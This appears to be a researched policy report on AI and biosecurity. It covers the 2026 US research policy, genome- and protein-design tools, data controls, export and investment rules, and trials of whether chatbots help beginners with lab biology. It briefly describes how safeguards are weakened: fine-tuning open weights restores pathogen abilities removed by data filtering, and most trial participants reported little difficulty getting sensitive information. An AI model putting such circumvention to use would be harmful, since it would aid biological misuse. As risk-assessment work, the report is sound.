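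A broad restriction could also stop a lot of useful research. *Virologist Opinions* warns that poorly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce biological risk. For example, vaccine developers may need to predict how a virus could mutate to escape immunity so that they can make a vaccine that lasts, even though these predictions concern one of the seven dangerous outcomes.

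A rule on computer-only work would also be difficult to enforce. An institution can inspect the special rooms, equipment and trained staff that a laboratory needs to work with dangerous pathogens. But a scientist can run design software on a rented computer, and a university may never know unless the scientist reports it. The rule would therefore mainly affect people who were already willing to follow it.

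The main argument against the exemption is that designs can spread. If a federally funded group publishes a dangerous design, the policy will stop other federally funded laboratories from making it, but not a privately funded laboratory or one abroad. Nobody can reliably recall a file once others have downloaded it. The policy suggests, but does not require, that journals consider stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous research, and scientists can post their work online before submitting it to a journal.

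Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, screened about 52,000 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists share papers before peer review. They describe this as the first systematic analysis of dual-use research on such sites. If they are right, the government wrote its policy with little evidence about how often risky designs become public.

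*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, an article on how to review biological AI models, points out that scientists once needed animal experiments to learn how mutations affect a virus with pandemic potential and which hosts it can infect. AI models can increasingly predict the answers. As the predictions improve, a policy that restricts only the experiments will control less of the dangerous knowledge. Someone would still have to make and test the virus to confirm a prediction, so the exemption is easier to defend while predictions remain unreliable.

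The case for the exemption is strongest for general-purpose software, which has many peaceful uses and whose developers can't foresee every design made with it. The case is weaker for a project whose stated aim is to design an agent with one of the seven dangerous traits. The government could require a short review of those projects and keep the rest exempt, although vaccine researchers would still need a way to get through the review quickly.

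*Dual-Use Virology Research in the Age of AI*, by Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey, was published in *Nature* in 2026. It argues that dual-use policies should be updated to reflect new risks from technologies such as AI while recognizing the benefits of genetically modifying viruses, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. A government could do this by reviewing certain computational projects or by training the people who review laboratory proposals to recognize what AI makes possible. Such training would fit within the 2026 policy.

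### The monitoring group and the agencies' guidance

The policy has the White House science office, OSTP, convene a group of federal agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, rather than restricting computer-only research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the group's role more broadly, as an oversight body that will review how scientists use and develop the technology. The policy gives the group no power to stop a project or demand information from an AI developer, sets no deadline for its first meeting, and doesn't require it to publish its findings.

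The group could still be useful if it tells OSTP when designs become reliable enough to justify a change. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years. AI can change a lot in that time, but OSTP can revise the policy sooner.

Much depends on the agencies' guidance, but the policy gives them 180 days to issue it (until 16 January 2027) in one passage and 120 days (until 17 November 2026) in another. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, used the earlier deadline in its notice to scientists, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

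On 24 November, a week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School still listed the research policy among future changes to watch and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. NIH had moved faster on DNA screening, issuing guidance on 13 November, eight days after the White House released the screening policy. It gave researchers until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA from certified suppliers.

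The delay matters most to scientists whose work is already on hold. In July 2025, NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments it had identified as potentially dangerous, according to Reason (2025). Under the 2026 policy, the suspension continues, and these scientists cannot find out whether they may resume until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review process.

NIH is also rewriting its biosafety rules, which currently cover research with engineered or synthetic DNA and RNA at institutions it funds. According to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026), the new version would extend to toxins and unmodified pathogens. It would apply to research "in laboratory settings", so work done entirely on a computer would apparently remain outside these rules too.

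## AI tools that design proteins and genomes

The US research policy of July 2026 mostly does not cover work done only on computers. Few rules apply directly to biological design tools, so whether this is wise depends on what the tools can do and how well other safeguards work.

### How a design tool works

Developers train design tools on large collections of natural sequences or structures. They often have the model predict a hidden part of a sequence, then adjust the model when its prediction is wrong. After millions of examples, the model has learned regularities in how living things are put together, including some that biologists have not worked out. The New York Times (2026) compares these regularities to grammar, because DNA that breaks the rules is meaningless to a cell.

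A scientist gives the tool a goal or a starting point, such as the shape of a protein that a drug should attach to. The tool proposes candidate designs, often thousands, and other software discards those that look unlikely to work. Someone then has to make and test the rest.

Design tools are usually much smaller than the models behind chatbots. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that most had between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Developers had adapted about one in five from an existing model. They most often used ESM-2, a model of protein sequences, which was the basis for 58 others. Progress seems to depend more on good data than on computing power. According to the National Academies, such data are scarce in biology, apart from sequences and structures.

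### What the National Academies found in 2025

In March 2025 the National Academies judged that these tools could already design toxins but that none "currently possesses the capability to design a virus de novo" (from scratch). The committee knew of no biological dataset suitable for training a model to do so. It also considered whether the tools could make an existing pathogen more harmful. It thought they might be able to model some very specific features linked to virulence, but lacked enough data and could not easily capture the many interactions involved.

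Because the models depend heavily on data, the committee suggested monitoring datasets for early warning. Under its proposed "if-then" strategy, the Department of Defense and the government's AI safety institute would decide in advance which developments should prompt a closer look. For example, if researchers assembled a certain kind of dataset, officials would test whether models had gained the corresponding ability. If a model could "predictably generate" a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess the risk of its use in weapons.

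The strategy doesn't restrict anything until there is evidence of a new ability, which spares researchers from rules based on guesses. But it works only if somebody is watching for that evidence and can act quickly, because a developer may publish a model on the same day that outsiders learn what it can do.

### Sixteen viruses that infect bacteria

Six months after the Academies' report, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, posted a paper on new viruses with AI-written genomes. Science News reported in *AI generated its first working genome* that other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper. King, Driscoll and colleagues published the reviewed version, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in the journal *Science* in August 2026.

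Researchers used Evo 1 and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA from across the tree of life, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. According to The New York Times, the models generated 700,000 candidates and the researchers made 285 of them. Sixteen of those, about one in 18, produced working viruses, but nobody knows how many of the discarded candidates would have worked.

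These 16 successes relied heavily on existing biology. The team's template was ΦX174, a natural virus with only 11 genes that scientists have studied for close to a century. The team had to train the models further on about 15,000 sequences from the same family of viruses before they could write anything like it. The team also checked every candidate against rules derived from natural genomes and made only the most promising ones.

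King and colleagues report that the new viruses still differed from every known natural phage, and that one used a DNA-packaging protein from a distant relative. Some multiplied faster than ΦX174. A mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that were resistant to ΦX174, while a similar mixture of natural viruses did not. That could make them useful against bacterial infections, since bacteria often evolve resistance to treatment. But Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at the University of Oxford who was not involved, told The New York Times that the viruses were not radically new and relied on the same underlying biology as natural ones.

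Whether this overturns the Academies' finding depends on what counts as "from scratch". The models were the first AI models to write whole genomes, but they worked from a template and thousands of closely related genomes. The committee's trigger for a weapons assessment also includes the word "predictably", and one success in 18 falls short of that. A government that wanted early warning would probably treat the result as a reason to start the assessment anyway.

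The study shows that a model can learn enough from DNA alone to write a small genome that works, but it provides much weaker evidence about viruses that infect people. Crook said more experiments were needed to find out whether the models do as well with other groups of viruses. ΦX174 is also an unusually easy case, because it is small, safe and thoroughly understood, and the team could see in a dish of bacteria whether a design worked. To cause a pandemic, a virus would have to spread from person to person and make them ill. The Academies found that models had limited ability to predict either trait, and experiments in a dish of bacteria cannot test for them.

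The Evo developers had also left out data on viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi. That makes the models safer, but it means the experiment doesn't show how well a similar model would do with those data included.

Moritz Hanke, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told The New York Times that the precaution was commendable because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing".

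### How many tools are risky, open or safeguarded

Few other developers have taken such precautions. Two surveys give rough figures. RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools (Webster et al., 2025). Zakaria's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026) describes the method. The team found 1,131 tools, mostly in published papers, and shortlisted 367 that might be at the leading edge. It then chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks and designs, and rated each for abilities relevant to misuse, maturity and availability.

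The results for those 57 tools come from RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The table also includes Epoch AI's later survey, which did not rate risk.

| | Global Risk Index | Epoch AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools found | 1,131 | 1,196, released since September 2024 |
| Examined most closely | 57 | 72 |
| Risk | 13 "Red" (high concern); 15 "Amber" (need individual follow-up) | Not rated |
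| Openness | More than 60 percent of the tools rated Red are open source | 58 percent share the code to run the model; 23 percent share its weights |
| Documented safeguards | Not part of the rating results above | 3.2 percent of all models; 1.4 percent without the leading chatbot models |

Nearly a quarter of the 57 tools were rated Red. The team picked the 57 from those most likely to have advanced abilities, so that share can't be applied to all design tools. A Red rating also does not prove that a tool could produce a working pathogen. Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools, which would give a better idea of what they can do.

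The ratings will soon be outdated, since most of the 57 tools were released in the 18 months before the research. RAND is therefore building an observatory that will keep assessing new tools and provide summaries to the public and more detail to governments. In its spring 2026 review of the field, NTI described progress since the previous edition as steady and incremental.

Epoch AI used language models to sort through about 34,000 papers and extract details, which made a large survey possible but probably introduced some mistakes. Staff manually checked every model recorded as having a safeguard, so the survey is more likely to have missed safeguards than to have included ones that don't exist.

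The leading chatbot models accounted for more than half of all the models with safeguards. Epoch AI's percentages imply that only about 17 specialized biological models had any, and that the developers of about six of those had filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data. Only 2.5 percent of all the models had a documented pre-release risk assessment.

These figures are low, but they don't measure danger directly. Many of the models, such as those that predict whether a drug molecule will bind to a protein, may not need a safeguard. The share of high-risk tools with safeguards would be more informative. Epoch AI has removed the safeguard entries from its public database, presumably to avoid guiding people to unprotected tools, but researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for them.

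### Leaving pathogen data out of training

Unlike chatbots, protein and genome models cannot refuse to help with a weapon, because, as Chan and colleagues point out, they cannot detect what the user intends. Their developers therefore rely more on controlling what goes into a model and who can use it.

The simplest precaution is to leave certain data out of training, as the Evo team did. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that filtering training data is becoming more common for biological tools. Filtering suits academic groups because it costs little, needs no staff once the model is finished, and still lets them publish the model.

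There is some evidence that leaving viral data out of a model's training limits its abilities with viruses, at least at first. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites results from two models. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers left out viral proteins. Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, did poorly on prediction tasks involving human viruses.

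The protection from leaving out data may not last once a developer publishes the model's weights, since other people can then train the model further. Some of the same researchers found that training a model on the type of data that had been left out restored part of its ability to make predictions about human viruses. They measured predictions and did not make a virus, so the result doesn't show that the model could design one that worked. Epoch AI also warns that the protection may not last, and says that the presence of a safeguard is not evidence that nobody can misuse a model.

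Data exclusion still stops people who can use a finished model but can't retrain one. Everyone else has to find suitable data and do the extra work of retraining, which is less of an obstacle when the data is easy to get.

### Restricting the most sensitive data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controls on pathogen data. They sort the data into five levels by how much each type might help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make viruses with pandemic potential more dangerous than their natural forms. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls at a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering.

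Scientists would work with the most sensitive levels of data in a "trusted research environment". An approved scientist sends a program to the secure computer that stores the data, rather than downloading the data. Only results that someone has checked can leave. If the scientist trains a model there on highly hazardous data, the model's weights stay inside too. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models, which might require special computing facilities.

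The proposal focuses on new data that are not yet generally available. It can do little about public data, which anyone may have copied. It would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because scientists need to share those data quickly.

Its main assumption is that models need particular kinds of data to gain dangerous abilities, especially laboratory measurements of what a virus does. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from ordinary sequences, which are plentiful and mostly public, restricting the laboratory measurements would achieve much less. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and say they would then have to revise the levels.

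Restricting biological data can also conflict with science policy. The National Academies want federal agencies to create large public datasets suitable for training AI, because a shortage of good data is holding back useful tools as well as harmful ones. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave most data unrestricted, so the conflict is over data on dangerous viruses, which vaccine researchers need too. Approved vaccine researchers could still use the data under the proposal, but a small laboratory or one in a poorer country might find it hard to get approval.

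### Vetting the users

A developer can also keep the model on its own computers and decide who may use it. NTI has published a framework for this "managed access" that covers judging how risky a tool is, setting different levels of access, and verifying that users are legitimate. A developer might leave a low-risk tool open to everyone and ask for proof of a scientific purpose before giving access to a riskier one.

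This resembles the customer checks that DNA suppliers make, but it applies before anyone has a design. It also avoids the main weakness of data exclusion, because users never receive the weights and can't retrain the model without the developer's help. A developer can withdraw access if it learns of misuse.

Vetting users and hosting a model take work. A company that sells access already has customer accounts and staff to manage them. But universities produce most of the publicly documented biological models, and a research group that builds a tool for one paper may have nobody to vet users or maintain a server for years afterward. Scientists also value being able to inspect and improve each other's models, which is harder when they can't download them. Only 3.8 percent of the models in Epoch AI's survey were available solely through the developer's own interface. It is too late to start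 vetting users of tools that are already public.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes design tools as components of increasingly automated biological work. Zakaria warns that connecting them to a general-purpose model that can plan and reason could make misuse easier by reducing the expertise a user needs. But the general-purpose model could also provide a safeguard, because it can refuse requests that the design tool itself could not. This would protect only against misuse through a well-guarded chatbot. People could still run the design tool themselves or use an open model with its safeguards removed.

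### Why AI laws mostly miss these tools

Governments wrote most of their rules for powerful AI models with chatbots in mind, and often used computing power to decide which models to cover. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, argues that computing power is a fairly good predictor of what a chatbot can do, but that it is an open question whether the same is true for biological design tools.

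Among biological models whose developers reported the computing used in training, Epoch AI found a range of 10^17 to 10^24 operations. Biden's 2023 threshold of 10^23 would have covered only models near the top of that range.

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that generates only DNA or protein sequences doesn't fit that description, however large it is. Under the guidelines, a model like Evo 2 is therefore probably not general-purpose, although a lawyer could argue that it is because it handles many biological tasks.

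The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, which probably covers many university tools. A large chatbot that can design proteins would count as general-purpose because of its other abilities, so the EU's rules apply to it but probably not to a specialized tool that does the same work.

### Export controls and investment rules

In 2021 the Commerce Department extended US export controls to software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences, but only if it is made for DNA synthesizers and assemblers that are also controlled. A standalone protein-design model would not be covered. The controls also generally don't apply to software that its developer has published for anyone to download, so they don't cover most of the tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red.

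Controls on computer chips don't help much either. Zakaria notes that design tools often escape them because many need only modest computing power to build. The 1,131 tools in the index come from 76 countries, so one country's export controls would have little effect on tools that people can get elsewhere.

The US Treasury can stop Americans from investing in certain foreign technology companies. Since January 2025, its rules have barred them from making certain investments in Chinese companies that develop very large AI models. The law firm Pillsbury lists the limits as 10^25 operations for AI models in general and 10^24 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. The biological limit is again lower, but it equals the largest figure Epoch AI found for any biological model, so it can have affected only a very small number of companies.

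In October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader rule. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would drop the computing limits and prohibit covered investments in companies that develop any AI system. A company would count as a developer even if it only extended someone else's model for commercial use, so a Chinese drug company that adapted an open protein model for a commercial product could fall under the ban.

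The proposal also adds biotechnology. A summary in the National Law Review quotes a list of prohibited technologies that includes "certain computational or bioinformatics tools", along with DNA sequencing equipment and software for automated laboratories. The scope of the prohibition depends on which tools "certain" covers, because bioinformatics ranges from genome design to programs that draw family trees of plants.

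Besides China, the rule would apply to companies from Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro regime, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An investor who broke the rule could face a fine of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The public has until 7 December 2026 to comment, and the existing rules stay in force until a final version takes effect.

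The Treasury aims to keep American money from strengthening rival countries' military and intelligence capabilities, and the rule would do little about misuse by individuals. Legal 500's *Implementing COINS* (2026) stresses that the rule restricts transactions, such as buying shares or forming certain joint ventures, and wouldn't ban all licensing of Chinese drugs. An American university could still publish a powerful design tool for anyone to download, including the Chinese companies in which Americans could no longer invest.

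## Whether chatbots help people do dangerous biology

Researchers have used three kinds of test to see whether chatbots could guide an inexperienced person through laboratory work. The table orders the tests by how closely they resemble real laboratory work.

| Kind of test | What researchers measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question test | Correct answers to hard biology questions | Whether a chatbot has the knowledge | Whether a person could act on the answers |
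| Planning exercise | The quality of a written plan, as judged by experts | Whether AI improves the plan | Whether the plan would work |
| Physical experiment | Laboratory tasks completed | Whether AI improves results at the bench | Whether other people, tasks or models would give the same result |

Question tests are quick to repeat on each new model, so there are many of them. Experiments take months, so there are few.

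### The planning studies of 2024

RAND (2024) was one of two early studies with comparison groups published that year. In it, 36 people with different levels of expertise planned a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Compared with the internet-only group, people who used one chatbot wrote slightly worse plans and people who used another wrote slightly better ones. The chatbots gave some troubling answers, but these generally matched information that was easy to find online. RAND concluded that chatbots did not substantially increase the risk from planning an attack.

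The participants used public chatbots, which sometimes refused to help. The study therefore tested the models with their safeguards, and could not show how much the models would have helped without them. RAND wanted a more sensitive test, with more models, more researchers and less random variation.

OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students, and gave them a research version of GPT-4 that refused less often. Graders scored the answers on a 10-point scale. With AI, the biologists' average accuracy score rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. But the biologists' larger gains are weak evidence that people who already know some biology get more out of a chatbot than beginners do.

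These studies are now mainly of historical interest. They found little or no uplift from 2023 models, which is weak evidence about models released two or three years later. They also assessed only written plans, and an expert grading a plan can spot errors but can't be sure that a plan without obvious errors would work.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and their colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical questions that come up when virology experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Many questions include an image, such as a photograph of a result to interpret.

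Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one. A single mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so a person who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that even specialists scored only 22.2 percent on average. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or help from colleagues. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, did better than 94 percent of the experts, even on questions in the experts' own specialties.

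Newer models are still measured against the same experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, places the Beam model among the highest scorers on the test's text-only questions, on which experts averaged 21.1 percent. The text-only part leaves out 172 of the test's 279 questions because they require images. A model's score on it therefore can't be compared directly with a score on the full test, and doesn't measure whether the model can interpret what a person sees at the lab bench.

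The test shows that a chatbot can give advice that people once had to get from an experienced colleague. It doesn't measure uplift, because it compares models with experts. Its questions also include the technical details that matter, which a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know to mention.

When models did worse than experts on question-and-answer tests, developers could cite the results as a reason not to worry. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, points out that this argument no longer works because models now beat experts on most of these tests. But a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, so researchers need tests that involve people.

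### Beginners with chatbots on computer tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift directly by giving beginners eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Some participants could use several leading models, while others had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 5.1 percent with the internet and 27.7 percent with AI, which was above the experts' average. On a related test about pathogens that could be used as weapons, beginners scored 10.4 percent without AI and 41.3 percent with it, compared with 31.0 percent for experts. Experts still scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5 percent compared with 25.3 percent for beginners with AI.

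The best model available to the beginners scored 49.2 percent on that molecular biology test when it worked alone, about twice the beginners' score. The beginners chose a weaker model, asked poor questions or rejected good answers. They did better than the best model alone on one very broad test of academic knowledge, scoring 27.8 percent to its 21.1 percent.

With AI, beginners' accuracy in the study rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large improvement, though beginners with AI were still wrong more than four times in five. The study's headline figure, "4.16× more accurate", is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rather than accuracy.

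Beginners also had trouble telling which of their answers were right. When they said they were completely confident, those with AI scored about 45 percent on average and those in the internet group about 35 percent. A person following such advice in a laboratory would often be sure of a wrong step.

Several limitations make the study's results less certain. Only ten people did the written tests, although each answered many questions and alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47 people did the longer programming tasks. A few participants found questions from two of the tests posted online. The experts had tighter time limits than the beginners on the longest tasks, so the comparison with experts is only approximate.

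AI made no clear difference on one long task about designing virology experiments. The internet group scored 58.2 percent and the AI group scored 53.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because both groups received the key scientific paper, and much of a chatbot's value may lie in finding the right source. But they also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the task can't show whether that explanation is right.

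Participants seldom complained about safeguards. The abstract says that 89.6 percent "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information, but the main text says only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. A participant who ran into a refusal and didn't write about it would be counted among the 89.6 percent. The figure is evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 did little to stop this kind of work, but it doesn't precisely measure how often they failed.

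### The laboratory trial

The strongest evidence on physical lab work comes from a randomized trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. Earlier hands-on studies were pilots with ten or fewer participants, or covered only short tasks.

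The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

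Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but not technique, and gave them goals without explaining how to reach them. Participants also had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All the materials were low-risk, and the virus was a harmless one that cannot reproduce by itself. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

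The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Together, these tasks approximate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three, as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent).

The next table gives the results for every task. The percentages come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the trial team. The numbers of people were calculated from those percentages and the group sizes.

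| Task | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (7%) | 4 (5%) |

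The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant, with 51 of 64 succeeding with AI and 40 of 64 without. This comparison is somewhat weaker because people who stay to the end of a study may differ from those who drop out. It was also one of several comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

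### Which effects the trial could not exclude

So few people succeeded that one or two could have changed the main result. The AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

A 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The observed difference is 5.2 minus 6.6, or −1.4 percentage points. The usual textbook formula gives a standard error of about 3.8 points, and going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −8.8 to +6.1. That formula is unreliable when successes are this rare. Hong and colleagues used a method that works better with small numbers and got a range from −9.9 to +6.9.

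At the top of that range, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 13.5 percent. In a group of 77, about 10 people would succeed instead of 5. The trial therefore did not rule out that AI doubles a beginner's chance of completing the core tasks, or that it lowers that chance.

The trial did provide evidence against a very large effect. When planning it, the team expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed, a difference of 21.6 percentage points. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, a difference of 15 points. Both differences are far outside the interval.

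The low success rates also made the trial worse at detecting a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By a standard formula, a new trial would need roughly 250 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

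Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of beginners could do a task without AI, then by this estimate about 28 percent could do it with AI, with an interval from 15 to 52 percent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

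The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that made up the tasks, and participants with AI finished growing their cells about six days sooner on average. This pattern is hard to dismiss as luck, although someone who gets ahead early tends to stay ahead, so the steps aren't independent. The results seem to show that AI in mid-2025 gave beginners a modest advantage on parts of the work, but not whether this was enough to help more of them finish.

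The average is also a poor guide to the most capable beginners, who would matter most for security. Hong and colleagues found no group that benefited more than others, such as people with more experience of biology or chatbots. But they could check this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the other core tasks.

### Where the chatbots gave wrong advice

The participants' conversations with the chatbots help explain why the effect was small. According to Hong and colleagues, people got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They had much more trouble assembling DNA, because they needed the chatbot to analyze sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models often got both wrong. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group did, but they didn't ask for the correct ones any sooner.

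Beginners may not spot such mistakes, which is one reason a test written by experts can overestimate how much a chatbot helps beginners.

Participants also didn't make full use of the chatbots. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, which makes sense for a skill that is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

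Using AI more did not clearly lead to more success at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### Whether the result holds for later models

The trial started with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available in the sixth week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last. The result therefore measures how beginners did with mid-2025 models, which developers have since replaced several times.

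There are good reasons to expect more uplift from newer models. The worst problem in the trial was wrong advice about sequences and materials, a failure of knowledge and reasoning that developers can fix with better software. Hong and colleagues mention that systems built specifically for biology already make fewer such errors. People are also getting more practice with chatbots, and other companies are building tools that make the models easier to use. For these reasons, the team warns against treating its result as an estimate of the worst case.

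Even so, models with better test scores may not help people do better laboratory work. Models had already overtaken experts on question-based tests when the trial began, yet the trial found a much smaller effect than most specialists expected. A newer model with a still higher score could also help less than expected, especially if beginners are held back by their manual technique or by how they use the model.

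One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, proposes repeating it about twice a year with several models at once. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, too little time for an eight-week experiment, but regular trials could show whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions. The author considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

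The METR post acknowledges a weakness in this schedule. If a trial finds a problem months after a release, a developer can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts itself, but not on one whose weights anyone has been able to download.

A repeat would also need an agreed standard for how much uplift is alarming. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is their judgment, so it gives only a rough sense of scale. Fivefold uplift is about twice the upper limit of the estimate for a typical task in the 2025 trial. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

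### What developers find in their own tests

AI companies also run uplift tests before they release a model. Unlike most outsiders, they can test a model with its safeguards switched off. But many of these tests are small. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

Anthropic's results show a gradual increase in how much its models help. In March 2025 the company reported that beginners wrote somewhat better plans with its model, but that even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail. In tests two months later, Claude Opus 4 helped enough that the results contributed to Anthropic's decision to release it under stricter safeguards.

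Anthropic has since tested people with more training. It reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 test reported with Claude Mythos Preview, biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without. The difference was statistically significant, but graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable.

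On 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

The laboratory trial tested beginners using the models of mid-2025, while Anthropic was describing a newer model used by people with money, equipment and presumably trained staff. Wrong advice and lack of skill limited the beginners but would hold such people back much less, so the two accounts need not conflict.

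Anthropic's statement still deserves some caution. The word "significantly" doesn't specify how large the effect was, and the company designed the tests, chose the participants and interpreted the results itself. A company may want to seem responsible or to advertise its model's abilities, but it also has a commercial reason to avoid conclusions that would delay a release. Outsiders can't easily tell which pressure is stronger. The statement is most useful as a warning that a result about beginners can't be applied to everyone.

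### Skill, materials and comparison groups

The laboratory trial partly supports sceptics who see hands-on skill as the main barrier to making a pathogen. About 94 percent of participants failed to complete the core tasks, whether or not they had AI. At least some beginners failed despite having a fully equipped laboratory and expert-level answers to written questions.

But the results for individual tasks only partly fit the argument. Specialists had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it takes steady technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the internet group managed it anyway, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, even though much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right sequences and materials before any hands-on work.

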